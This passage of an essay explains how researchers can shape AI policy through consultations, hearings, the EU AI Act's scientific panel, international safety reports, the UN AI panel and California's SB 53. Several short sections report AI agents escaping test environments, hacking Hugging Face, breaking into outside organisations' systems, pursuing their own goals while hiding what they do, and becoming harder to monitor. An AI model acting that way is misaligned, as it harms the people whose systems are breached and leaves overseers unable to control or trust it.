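None of this fully solves the problem of attribution. Costa and Desmarais note in *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking* that many outsiders typically argue for the same change, and that earlier studies disagree about whose participation matters. Maraam Dwidar, whose research is summarised in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies respond especially to coalitions of different kinds of organisations, so a researcher might do better to sign a joint comment with, say, a consumer group and a company. Rachel Augustine Potter, whose work is summarised in the same piece, found that agencies under pressure from interest groups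 strategically shorten the process and write complicated proposals, which presumably makes it harder for a busy academic to respond in time.

### Turning a vague comment into a usable one

Suppose the Commission consults on draft guidance for Article 55 of the AI Act and, under section 4 of the draft, providers should "report the results of model evaluations". A researcher might write: "Current evaluations are unreliable, and the rules should require rigorous testing." An official could agree and still have no specific wording to add to the guidance. The version below would be easier to use.

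| Part | Text of the comment |
|---|---|
| Provision | Section 4, reporting of evaluation results |
| Proposed wording | "For each test offered as evidence that a systemic risk is low, the provider shall report the number of independent test cases, the number of failures, and the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate. It shall also state how it checked whether the test cases had appeared in the training data." |
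| Reason | "No failures" means little without the number of tests. After 100 independent tests with no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. |
| Source | Reuel and colleagues (2024), on the lack of clarity about how to evaluate models comprehensively and reliably; standard binomial formula for the limits |

After *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. This assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the conditions the provider's claims cover. A hundred rewordings of one prompt wouldn't satisfy these assumptions, and a researcher who relied on such tests should say so in the comment before a company points it out.

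The request is narrower than a demand for "rigorous testing", and it would take providers little work because they should already have most of the numbers. The official can also accept the first sentence and reject the second. If the researcher has run such tests, the results belong in the comment too, since Gehrke and Paz report that agencies respond particularly to data missing from their own analysis. The same layout suits written feedback on a draft of the EU's code of practice.

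A language model can help lay out a consultation response but may weaken its argument. Spangher and colleagues had several models, the newest of them GPT-5, comment on real proposals. Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a claim by a human commenter. Outright opposition made up 30% of the human commenters' claims but only 5% of those from one of the models, GPT-5 mini. Newer models may do better, but a researcher who wants a proposal withdrawn ought to check that the draft comment includes that request.

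### Hearings, briefings and court briefs

Researchers need an invitation to testify at a legislative hearing, whereas they can answer a consultation without one. In the US Congress, the majority party on a committee invites most of the witnesses, and the minority can usually choose at least one. Committee staff look for candidates and often speak to them beforehand, so researchers they already know have a better chance. Witnesses submit written testimony, speak for about five minutes and take questions. The House of Representatives also requires witnesses from outside government to disclose relevant federal grants and payments from foreign governments.

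The mix of company and academic witnesses can change from one hearing to the next. In May 2023 a Senate subcommittee heard Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. In July the same subcommittee heard Dario Amodei of Anthropic and two professors, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Three company witnesses and three academics are far too few to show whether committees favour either group.

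Testimony is public, so it is easy to compare with later laws. At the May hearing, Altman proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models, but Congress did not create one that year or the next.

A private briefing for legislative staff gives a researcher more time than a hearing and lets the staff ask basic questions that a senator might avoid in public. It is probably better for explaining why a benchmark score is misleading. But briefings usually leave no public record, so outsiders can't check what the researcher told the staff or whether a company gave them the opposite advice.

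Courts take expert advice through amicus briefs, written arguments from people who aren't parties to a case. A lawyer normally has to file the brief, so researchers tend to join one that an advocacy group or law clinic is preparing. In *Google v. Oracle*, a copyright dispute over software interfaces, 83 computer scientists signed a brief supporting Google, and Google won in the Supreme Court in 2021. Many others also filed briefs supporting Google, and judges don't have to respond to any of them.

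### Open letters

Signing a letter takes minutes and mostly produces publicity. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Bengio and Russell. The letter made news around the world, but the leading companies kept training larger models.

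In April 2023 a group of members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act replied to the researchers' letter with one of their own, in which they shared some of the concern and promised rules for powerful general-purpose AI. They were already negotiating the Act, so one can safely credit the researchers' letter with no more than some extra urgency.

In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Within days OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that, by the company's account, ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Those terms resemble part of what the signatories wanted, but OpenAI had probably begun negotiating before most of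 them signed, and its managers may have wanted the same limits anyway. Unlike most academics who sign open letters, the employees were addressing people who had a decision to make that week and who needed their labour.

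## Serving on the EU's scientific panel for general-purpose AI

Under Article 68 of the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of part-time independent experts advises the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose models. A majority of its members can also issue a qualified alert, which the AI Office must process within two weeks, whereas recipients of a consultation reply or an open letter decide for themselves what to do next. The Commission appointed the first 60 members on 1 June 2026.

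### How the Commission chose the members

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's basic rules, including a cap of 60 members and a public call for applicants. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) ran from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Applicants then waited more than eight months for the result.

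The application was short: up to two pages on the applicant's motivation, a CV of about four pages and a declaration of interests. Applicants needed a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, and a record of scientific impact in AI or in the study of its effects. They also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas:

- evaluating what models can do and tend to do, including adversarial testing and forecasting;
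- methods for assessing risk;
- technical safeguards, such as safety fine-tuning, filters and watermarks;
- misuse, for instance to make biological weapons or manipulate whole populations;
- offensive hacking with AI;
- the developers' own security against leaks and theft;
- risks that arise from a model's own tendencies, such as deception or self-replication;
- measuring training compute and checking the figures companies report.

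The Commission also had to appoint one to three nationals of each EU country and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, as long as suitable people applied. At least four-fifths of the members had to come from this group of countries, which left no more than 12 seats for everyone else, including British and Swiss applicants. The Commission's list of members has 49 people from the group and 11 from outside it. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have three each, and Liechtenstein has none.

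The quotas probably affected applicants' chances considerably. A well-qualified German competed with all the other German applicants for three seats, while a suitable candidate from Malta may have had few rivals. When two candidates were equally qualified, the Commission preferred the one from the underrepresented gender.

Nationality quotas don't guarantee a spread of institutions. The University of Cambridge says the panel includes three current and two former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They are Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish, so the quotas don't prevent one British research centre from having ties to a twelfth of the panel.

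Qualified applicants who were not selected went onto a reserve list, which the Commission can use to fill vacancies. Members serve 24-month terms, which the Commission can renew. A researcher who missed the 2025 call will therefore probably have to wait until around June 2028, when some of the seats may go to current members.

### Who can't join

A member can't work for, or have a contract with, any provider of an AI system or a general-purpose model. This rule applied when people applied to join and continues throughout the term. Providers include many companies besides the leading AI laboratories, and a small firm that sells diagnostic software to hospitals may be one.

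The rule excludes research staff at AI companies, professors with a part-time industry post, paid consultants to AI companies and founders who sell an AI product. A doctoral student would have to choose between the panel and a summer internship at an AI company.

The scope of the ban on contracts is less clear. Read literally, the call would exclude anyone who pays for a ChatGPT subscription. But the regulation seems to cover only relationships that "could affect" an expert's independence, and the Commission presumably applies that narrower test.

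Former employees of AI companies can join the panel. One member, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI until 2024. Another, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Evaluators often test models under agreements with the developers, but the Commission evidently didn't disqualify people for working in that field.

Past ties go into the declaration of interests, which looks back five years. Applicants must list:

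- jobs, consultancies and unpaid posts at organisations with an interest in the panel's field;
- seats on those organisations' decision-making bodies, and on scientific advisory boards where they had a vote;
- research funding and other support, including support that went to their research institution;
- expert opinions or testimony they gave for an organisation in a regulatory, legislative or court process.

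The form also covers current investments above €10,000 in a relevant company, intellectual property that the panel's work might affect, and relevant interests of a spouse, parent or child. The Commission publishes members' declarations online, so relatives should know before the researcher applies.

A declared interest doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant. Officials can decide that no conflict exists, reject the applicant, or appoint them with restrictions, such as a ban on drafting or voting on certain opinions. This flexibility is probably necessary, because so many computer science academics have had ties to large technology companies that excluding them all would have left few candidates.

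The rules deal fairly well with current financial dependence, but in doing so they exclude the people who know unreleased models best. They do less about future dependence, because neither the regulation nor the call sets a waiting period before a former member can take a job at an AI company. A member who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid annoying a future employer.

### Time, pay and secrecy

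Under the call, panel members are expected to attend meetings "systematically", prepare for them, comment on documents and finish assigned tasks on time, and they can't send a deputy. The call doesn't set a number of hours. In its first six months, the panel held two regular meetings and one special meeting. The workload probably varies a lot between members, because the Commission normally gives each task to a rapporteur, who leads the drafting, and two contributors.

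The Commission pays only those three people, and only for tasks the AI Office has requested. Neither the regulation nor the call states a rate, and both refer to the Commission's general rules on paying experts. The Commission also reimburses travel and sometimes subsistence, within its budget. To pay every member at once, the AI Office would need 20 tasks running at the same time, each with different people.

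Members can start work on a qualified alert at any time, but the pay rule doesn't cover work they begin themselves. An academic would have to do it unpaid or persuade their university to count it as part of their job.

Another drawback is that members promise not to disclose confidential information they learn through the panel. A researcher could spend weeks on a company's unpublished test results without getting a paper from the work, although the Commission does publish the panel's opinions with any trade secrets removed.

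### What the panel can start and what the Commission decides

Members have some power to start things, but the Commission keeps almost all the power over companies.

| Action | What the panel can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Public hearing with outside parties | Three members can ask the chair for one | The chair and the panel's secretariat |
| Request for a provider's documents | A rapporteur can propose one with the backing of a third of the members (20 of 60) | The AI Office and the Commission |
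| Qualified alert | A majority of the members (31 of 60) can issue one | The panel |
| Evaluation of a model | Members can carry it out if the Commission appoints them | The Commission |
| Designation of a model as posing systemic risk | An alert can prompt it | The Commission |
| Corrective measures and fines | Members can advise on measures that follow an alert | The Commission |

A request for documents needs fewer votes than an alert but more approval from officials. The rapporteur must show that the task can't go ahead without the documents and that the request covers no more than the task requires. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses.

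Only the rapporteur and contributors can read the documents the company sends, and only for a limited time. This protects trade secrets, which would be harder to keep if all 60 panel members had access. But if the documents later support an alert, most of the members voting on it will have to rely on a summary by two or three colleagues.

Members who act on their own suspicion also seem to need the Commission's cooperation before they can get any evidence from the company. Only an appointed rapporteur can ask for documents, and members can't appoint one themselves.

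The panel also depends on the Commission for its organisation. The Commission selects the members and, on their recommendation, formally appoints the chair. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre provide the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Article 68 forbids members to take instructions from anyone, and there is no sign that officials have given any. Still, the rules protect the panel more thoroughly from AI companies than from the Commission.

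### From a suspicion to a designation

Suppose a company releases a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold for systemic risk. A panel member's university laboratory tests it and finds that it can break into ordinary office networks without human help, and that it does so more often than several models above the threshold. An alert might then proceed as follows.

1. The member shares the results with colleagues on the panel, and some of them repeat the tests. They need no permission from the AI Office to start.
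2. They choose a legal ground. An alert requires reason to suspect either a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that the model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. For the second ground, they would argue that the model is as capable as those above the threshold. They could also cite other criteria in the Act, such as the number of registered users.
3. They might want a hearing with outside security experts. The Commission would have to publish who took part and what they concluded, which could alert the company and any would-be attackers.
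4. At least 31 members vote for the alert. They send the AI Office the facts, their reasons and the company's contact details through a secure system.
5. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to close it or take further measures. It must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it takes any.
6. If it goes ahead, it can demand the company's own test records, evaluate the model or ask the company to reduce the risk. A rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise on these measures.
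7. The Commission may designate the model as one with systemic risk. The company would then owe the Article 55 duties, including state-of-the-art evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and adequate cybersecurity.

The panel no longer controls the outcome after the vote. The AI Office could disagree with the tests, decide that a different case is more urgent or ask for more information. If it asks for more information, the two weeks don't start until it has received it. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. The regulation's list of documents for publication doesn't mention alerts either, so the public might never hear of a closed alert.

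An alert about a model above the threshold would work differently, since the developer would normally have the Article 55 duties anyway. The members would need to identify a specific risk that the developer had missed or handled badly. That could be harder to show from outside, because the relevant evidence may be in the company's files.

The Commission can also open a case without an alert. An alert adds a deadline and a formal statement by a majority of the panel, which officials might find awkward to ignore.

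### What the panel has done since June 2026

When the panel began advising the Commission, the Commission couldn't yet enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It gained that power two months later, on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains.

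The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. On 9 October they held a special meeting about models that had escaped human control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The first two had become urgent after two incidents that summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and how an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations.

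The panel apparently didn't start the official inquiry. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told members at the October meeting that the AI Office had already sent its first requests for information to leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents earlier, but Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found them insufficient.

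Members then contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission wanted information on reports that new models are harder to monitor, a topic of the October meeting.

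This is fairly good evidence that the panel had some influence, because the Commission acknowledged it within weeks. But the Commission didn't say which questions came from members, and its staff might have asked most of them anyway. It is also too early to know whether the answers will lead to any measures.

Whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape during testing is in dispute, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption excludes such testing. If they are right, an alert about an unreleased model might achieve very little, however good the evidence.

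At the second regular meeting, on 23 November, members discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, loss of control, hacking, manipulation and weapons of mass destruction, and the Commission invited them to suggest topics. The Commission's report on the meeting and its page about the panel mention no qualified alert, opinion or rules of procedure. The panel could have issued an alert that wasn't made public, given the gap in the publication rules. If it hasn't, six months is a short time for a new committee whose members have other jobs.

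The panel could contribute to a public taxonomy, proposed by Martino Lena, that would make companies' important safety choices visible without telling them what to choose. Martino Lena argues that companies still decide out of sight what counts as "safe", when a test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that they don't have to disclose these choices as decisions. The panel's duties already include helping to develop tools and templates, and this work might make more use of a researcher's expertise than waiting for a model alarming enough to justify an alert.

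Some members have several such roles. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, also co-chairs the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced its own brief on the Hugging Face incident.

### The Advisory Forum

Researchers who work for AI companies can seek a place on another body, the AI Act's Advisory Forum. The Commission appointed the forum's members on the same day as the panel's. The forum has 174 members from industry (including start-ups), academia and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026).

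| | Scientific panel | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 174 |
| Term | Two years | Two years |
| Company employees | Excluded if the company provides AI | Included |
| Main subjects | General-purpose models and systemic risk | The whole Act, including standards and practical problems |
| Formal alerts | Yes | No |

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes the Forum's job as giving technical advice on a broad range of issues. The EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies have permanent roles in it, as do standards bodies.

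The Forum manages commercial interests by representing them openly. At its second meeting, on 16 November, members elected one co-chair for commercial views, from the Portuguese company Starkdata, and one for non-commercial views, from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* also records that members adopted rules of procedure and met in small groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents.

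An engineer who has tried to apply the Act to a product could tell the Forum which requirements are unclear or unworkable. The panel's academics may never have had that experience. But the engineer would be one of 174 people, many of whom represent organisations with opposing interests, and the Forum can't issue an alert if the Commission ignores its advice. The panel is the better choice for an academic who wants to influence how the AI Office tests or classifies a particular model.

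## Writing international and government-commissioned scientific reports

The EU panel advises officials on particular models and risks. Governments also commission broader reports, in which researchers explain existing research to people who won't read the original studies. Writing one gives a researcher no power over any company, but many governments may rely on the same few pages to understand the evidence.

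### Who does what on the International AI Safety Report

After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair a report on the safety of advanced AI. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's project page, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published updates in October and November 2025. Their *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition, followed in February 2026.

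The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report, and the second kept much the same structure.

| Role | Number in 2026 | Who chooses them | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | The UK government | Sets the scope, picks the writers, has the last word on the text |
| Lead writers | 2 | The chair | Lead the drafting of the whole report |
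| Chapter leads and core writers | 7 | The chair | Lead a chapter or write a larger share of the text |
| Writing group | 24 | The chair | Contribute to sections in their own fields |
| Senior advisers | 24 | The chair | Advise the writers and review the combined draft |
| Government-nominated advisers | 32 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Comment on drafts |
| Secretariat | 14 | The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Montreal research institute | Handles recruitment, collects comments and coordinates edits |

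Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025, and the whole cycle took about a year. Outside specialists read early drafts. The team then sent a combined draft to the government nominees, the senior advisers, some 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers took up comments "where appropriate", so no reviewer could insist on a change.

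A section author has to fit a large literature into very little space. The section on loss of control is about eight pages long, and the one on reliability is about five. Much of the work is probably deciding which studies to leave out and defending those decisions to reviewers who wanted them included.

Government nominees have limited power over the report. Under the 2024 rules, they meet at least twice for each report. If they can't agree, the chair decides, and a nominee who still objects can have the objection recorded in a footnote or an appendix. They aren't all officials or academics. The UK government's list shows the chief technology officer of Sony as Japan's nominee, and the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* says Australia chose a research director from its national science agency.

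There was no open competition to become a writer, so a researcher needs to be known to the chair or his advisers, most plausibly through published work on a section's subject. None of the 34 writers lists a leading AI developer as an affiliation, so employees of those companies had to contribute as reviewers.

The 2024 rules don't specify hours or pay. Under them, contributors are to be named publicly and share the credit, which in 2026 meant being one of 92 listed authors. Bommasani reports that more than a hundred people, including administrators, worked on the 2025 edition for many months. Writing a section is presumably similar to writing a short survey paper, but with far more reviewers. A lead writer would struggle to run a full research programme at the same time.

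Contributors also cannot make recommendations in the report itself. They can write that safety tests fail to detect some dangerous capabilities, but not that a law should require better tests. This makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support the same text. It also makes the report's influence very hard to trace, because there are no recommendations to compare with later laws.

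The chair's control over scope also affects which experts can contribute. After what Bengio describes as extensive consultation, the 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had included, so experts who could have influenced that edition on those subjects had little to contribute to the new one.

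The United States supported the first edition but not the second. Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a newsletter, quotes Bengio as confirming that the US government commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. Bengio called this "largely symbolic", which is right in the sense that publication did not require any government's signature. But the report is meant to give governments a shared view of the evidence, and it serves that purpose less well without the support of the country with most of the leading AI companies.

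### The UN's 40-member panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and anyone could apply. According to the UN's *FAQ* about the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied between 25 September and 31 October. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three-year terms, over US objections.

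About one applicant in 65 got a seat. Selection also considered region, gender, discipline and government nominations, with a limit of two members per nationality, so many excellent researchers must have missed out for reasons unrelated to their work.

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. The panel met in person in Madrid in April and released a preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. The report was ready for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

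The panel's remit is much wider than the safety report's, though it excludes military uses. The panel's preliminary report has findings in seven areas, from the science of AI to agriculture, jobs, human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards can't keep up with what AI systems can do.

Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also write shorter briefs on subjects they choose. The first, on 21 September, was about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The panel concluded that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, but was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing. Members published an unedited version while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Few academic papers are timed that well, but it is not known whether any leader read the brief.

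A UN official told reporters that panel members would be unpaid and should expect to give a significant amount of their own time, according to Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings. Researchers who are not on the panel may still be able to help, because it can form working groups and consult outside experts informally.

Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make rules, so a member's influence depends on whether officials use the findings in their own countries. The panel is too new for anyone to have shown that they do.

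### The dispute over the panel's independence

Governments agreed more easily on keeping the UN's AI panel independent of technology companies than on keeping it independent of governments. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence.

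Oweke points out that four of the panel's 40 members held primary posts at large US technology companies. Some of those companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. The EU's panel would have excluded all four, and lost their knowledge of current systems. Four people can't control a panel of 40, but their influence may be greater than their share of the seats, because a report on a technical subject often relies on the two or three members who understand it.

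A week after the preliminary report came out, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticised it for naming its funders without saying how much they gave or on what conditions. The funders were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology-sector wealth. The report contained no declarations of individual members' interests and relied heavily on evidence from AI developers, despite warning that developers carry out many of the safety assessments themselves.

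Tucker and colleagues also argue that the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research interests of some prominent members, and that the panel didn't explain how it chose its priorities. They say none of this is evidence of capture. Dignum herself served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, as the article discloses.

The UN says members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. UN staff provide support but don't direct the scientific work, and the UN doesn't review or approve the findings. These rules protect reasonably well against interference by UN officials, but less well against industry influence, because outsiders can't judge a conflict that a member has disclosed only in private. According to the report, "no member endorses every point", but readers can't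 tell who rejected what.

The dispute sharpened in September, when Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI companies it was assessing. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts".

An acknowledged conflict of interest doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. The panel's brief on OpenAI, published four days earlier, was unflattering to the company. But a donor who invested in an AI company might also want governments to pay more attention to catastrophic risk, so even harsh findings about loss of control could reflect a donor's influence. Publishing each member's declaration and explaining how the panel picks its subjects would help more than further assurances. Tucker and colleagues propose both, among other changes.

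### How both bodies differ from the climate panel

The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, described the safety report as inspired by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. Oweke places the UN's AI panel in the same tradition, but both the report and the AI panel omit the slowest parts of the IPCC model. The table draws on Bommasani, Oweke, and Tucker and colleagues for the climate panel.

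| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a main report | Six to seven years | About a year | Under four months for the first; annual from now on |
| Choice of authors | Governments and organisations nominate; a bureau of experts selects | The chair appoints | The Secretary-General recommends; the General Assembly appoints |
| Government approval | Line by line, for the summary for policymakers | None; nominees comment | None |
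| Review | Several rounds of outside review | Specialists first, then advisers, companies and civil society | No procedure in the founding resolution |
| Disagreement | Standard terms for uncertainty; dissenting comments attached | Footnotes or an appendix | A general note that members don't endorse every point |

Line-by-line approval lets a government delay a sentence it dislikes or have it softened. Oweke notes that the approval process has become harder as climate change has grown more political. The advantage is that a government can't easily dismiss a sentence it has approved. The AI bodies gave up that advantage, and the US response to the 2026 safety report shows the consequence fairly clearly, since the US could distance itself from the text even though it couldn't block it.

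For AI, speed is probably worth that trade-off. An IPCC-style assessment finished in December 2026 would have begun around 2020, roughly two years before ChatGPT's release. But fast work leaves less time for review, and Oweke says that the UN panel's short briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The IPCC also isn't an especially open model for handling conflicts of interest. According to Tucker and colleagues, its authors disclose their interests confidentially to a standing committee, whereas the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

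The two AI reports also provide less independent confirmation of each other than an official might assume. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, is listed as an author in Bengio and colleagues. Three members of the EU's scientific panel, including its chair, informally reviewed the safety report. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field and may make the work more consistent, but agreement between several bodies may partly reflect the views of the same people.

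### From a California report to a law

National and state reports can make recommendations, so their influence on law is easier to trace. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group on frontier models. The group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version in June. Bommasani, who would prefer NeurIPS to organise scientific consensus, was one of the report's principal authors.

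The report didn't support or oppose any particular bill. Three months after it was published, Newsom signed SB 53, by Scott Wiener, the state senator who had also written SB 1047. SB 53 includes many of the report's ideas, but most of them were already in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed.

| Idea in the report | SB 53 as signed | SB 1047, the vetoed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should disclose their safety practices | Large developers publish a safety framework, and developers publish a report with each new frontier model | Developers publish a safety protocol |
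| Protection for whistleblowers | Protects staff responsible for safety who report serious dangers | Similar protection |
| Incident reports from developers and users | Developers report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public can report too | Developers report within 72 hours |
| Assessment by outsiders, with legal protection for researchers | Developers disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments | Annual independent audits |
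| Thresholds that combine compute with other measures | 10²⁶ operations, plus annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | 10²⁶ operations, plus a training cost above $100 million |

At least one provision of SB 53 did not come from the report. Wiener put whistleblower protection into the bill in February 2025, before the draft report appeared. He added the disclosure and incident-reporting duties in July, after the final report, and presented those amendments as putting the working group's recommendations into effect. When Newsom signed the law, his office also said that the law built on the report.

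Those statements are strong evidence, but both men had reasons to credit the experts. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill and could now cite a report from respected academics to explain the change. Wiener needed Newsom's signature, and quoting the governor's own working group was an obvious way to get it.

SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework was also much easier for companies to accept than SB 1047's audits and liability, because companies were already writing such documents. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

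If the working group's report contributed a specific provision to SB 53, it was most likely the channel for the public to report incidents. The working group had suggested combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and SB 1047 had nothing similar. The report most clearly failed to influence the law on outside assessment. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed them, and the law gives no legal protection to researchers who test models without permission. SB 53 also uses a revenue threshold, although the report was sceptical of thresholds based on general features of a company.

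The report probably didn't supply most of the law's ideas, but it may well have influenced which parts of a vetoed bill were revived and made it easier for the governor to sign them. That would be a considerable effect for a few months of part-time work by academics, but it depended on a governor who wanted advice and a senator with a bill ready. Newsom chose the leaders, and they worked largely with colleagues from their own institutions, so other researchers couldn't simply apply to take part.

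### State committees and OECD expert groups

California is far from typical. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 US states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports, some only five pages long. The sample includes California's 2023 report on generative AI but not the state's 2025 report.

Migineishvili and colleagues scored how thoroughly each report discussed benefits and risks in nine areas, such as health and education. Benefits got more attention overall, and no report mentioned any risk from AI in farming. The researchers then compared the reports with 65 documents from the research literature on AI risks.

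| Risk | State reports | Research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 61% | 70% |
| Misinformation | 44% | 46% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 13% | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human ones | 0% | 48% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the states, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge, because the research documents set out to classify risks. A committee that wants to know whether chatbots can help with benefit claims has no particular reason to discuss weapons. But the gaps are largest where technical knowledge matters most, and state policymakers often lack that knowledge. Some of the state reports mainly summarise what invited speakers told the committee, so one good presentation by a local researcher may account for a noticeable part of the report.

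Migineishvili and colleagues cite a study by Parinandi and others in which states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. That doesn't show that the committees caused the laws, because a legislature that already wants to regulate AI is also more likely to set up a committee.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs standing groups of experts on subjects such as AI incidents and risk. Governments nominate some members, and others join through business, trade union, civil society and technical bodies or at the invitation of OECD staff. The groups mostly produce definitions, reporting formats and comparisons between countries. Members also do some work for other reports. The 2026 safety report used OECD research for its scenarios of how AI might develop.

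A definition can be adopted more widely than a recommendation. More than 50 experts helped to prepare the OECD's AI principles, which its member governments adopted in May 2019. A month later, the G20 countries endorsed principles drawn from them. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an "AI system", and the definition in the EU's AI Act follows it closely because EU negotiators set out to match the OECD's wording. Government delegates also negotiated the text before the OECD adopted it, so the experts were only partly responsible for the definition.

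## Joining working groups that draft codes of practice

The OECD's experts helped define which systems a law covers, whereas a code of practice describes what companies should do to obey the law. For the EU's AI Act, 13 independent experts, mostly academics, wrote a code for general-purpose models in about ten months, while hundreds of other people commented on their drafts.

### How a code fills in a legal duty

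Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable models to ensure adequate cybersecurity, but it doesn't define "adequate". The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) specified that companies would have to protect unreleased model weights against well-resourced attackers short of a state, including insiders. They would also have to reach at least the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, a requirement that an inspector can check.

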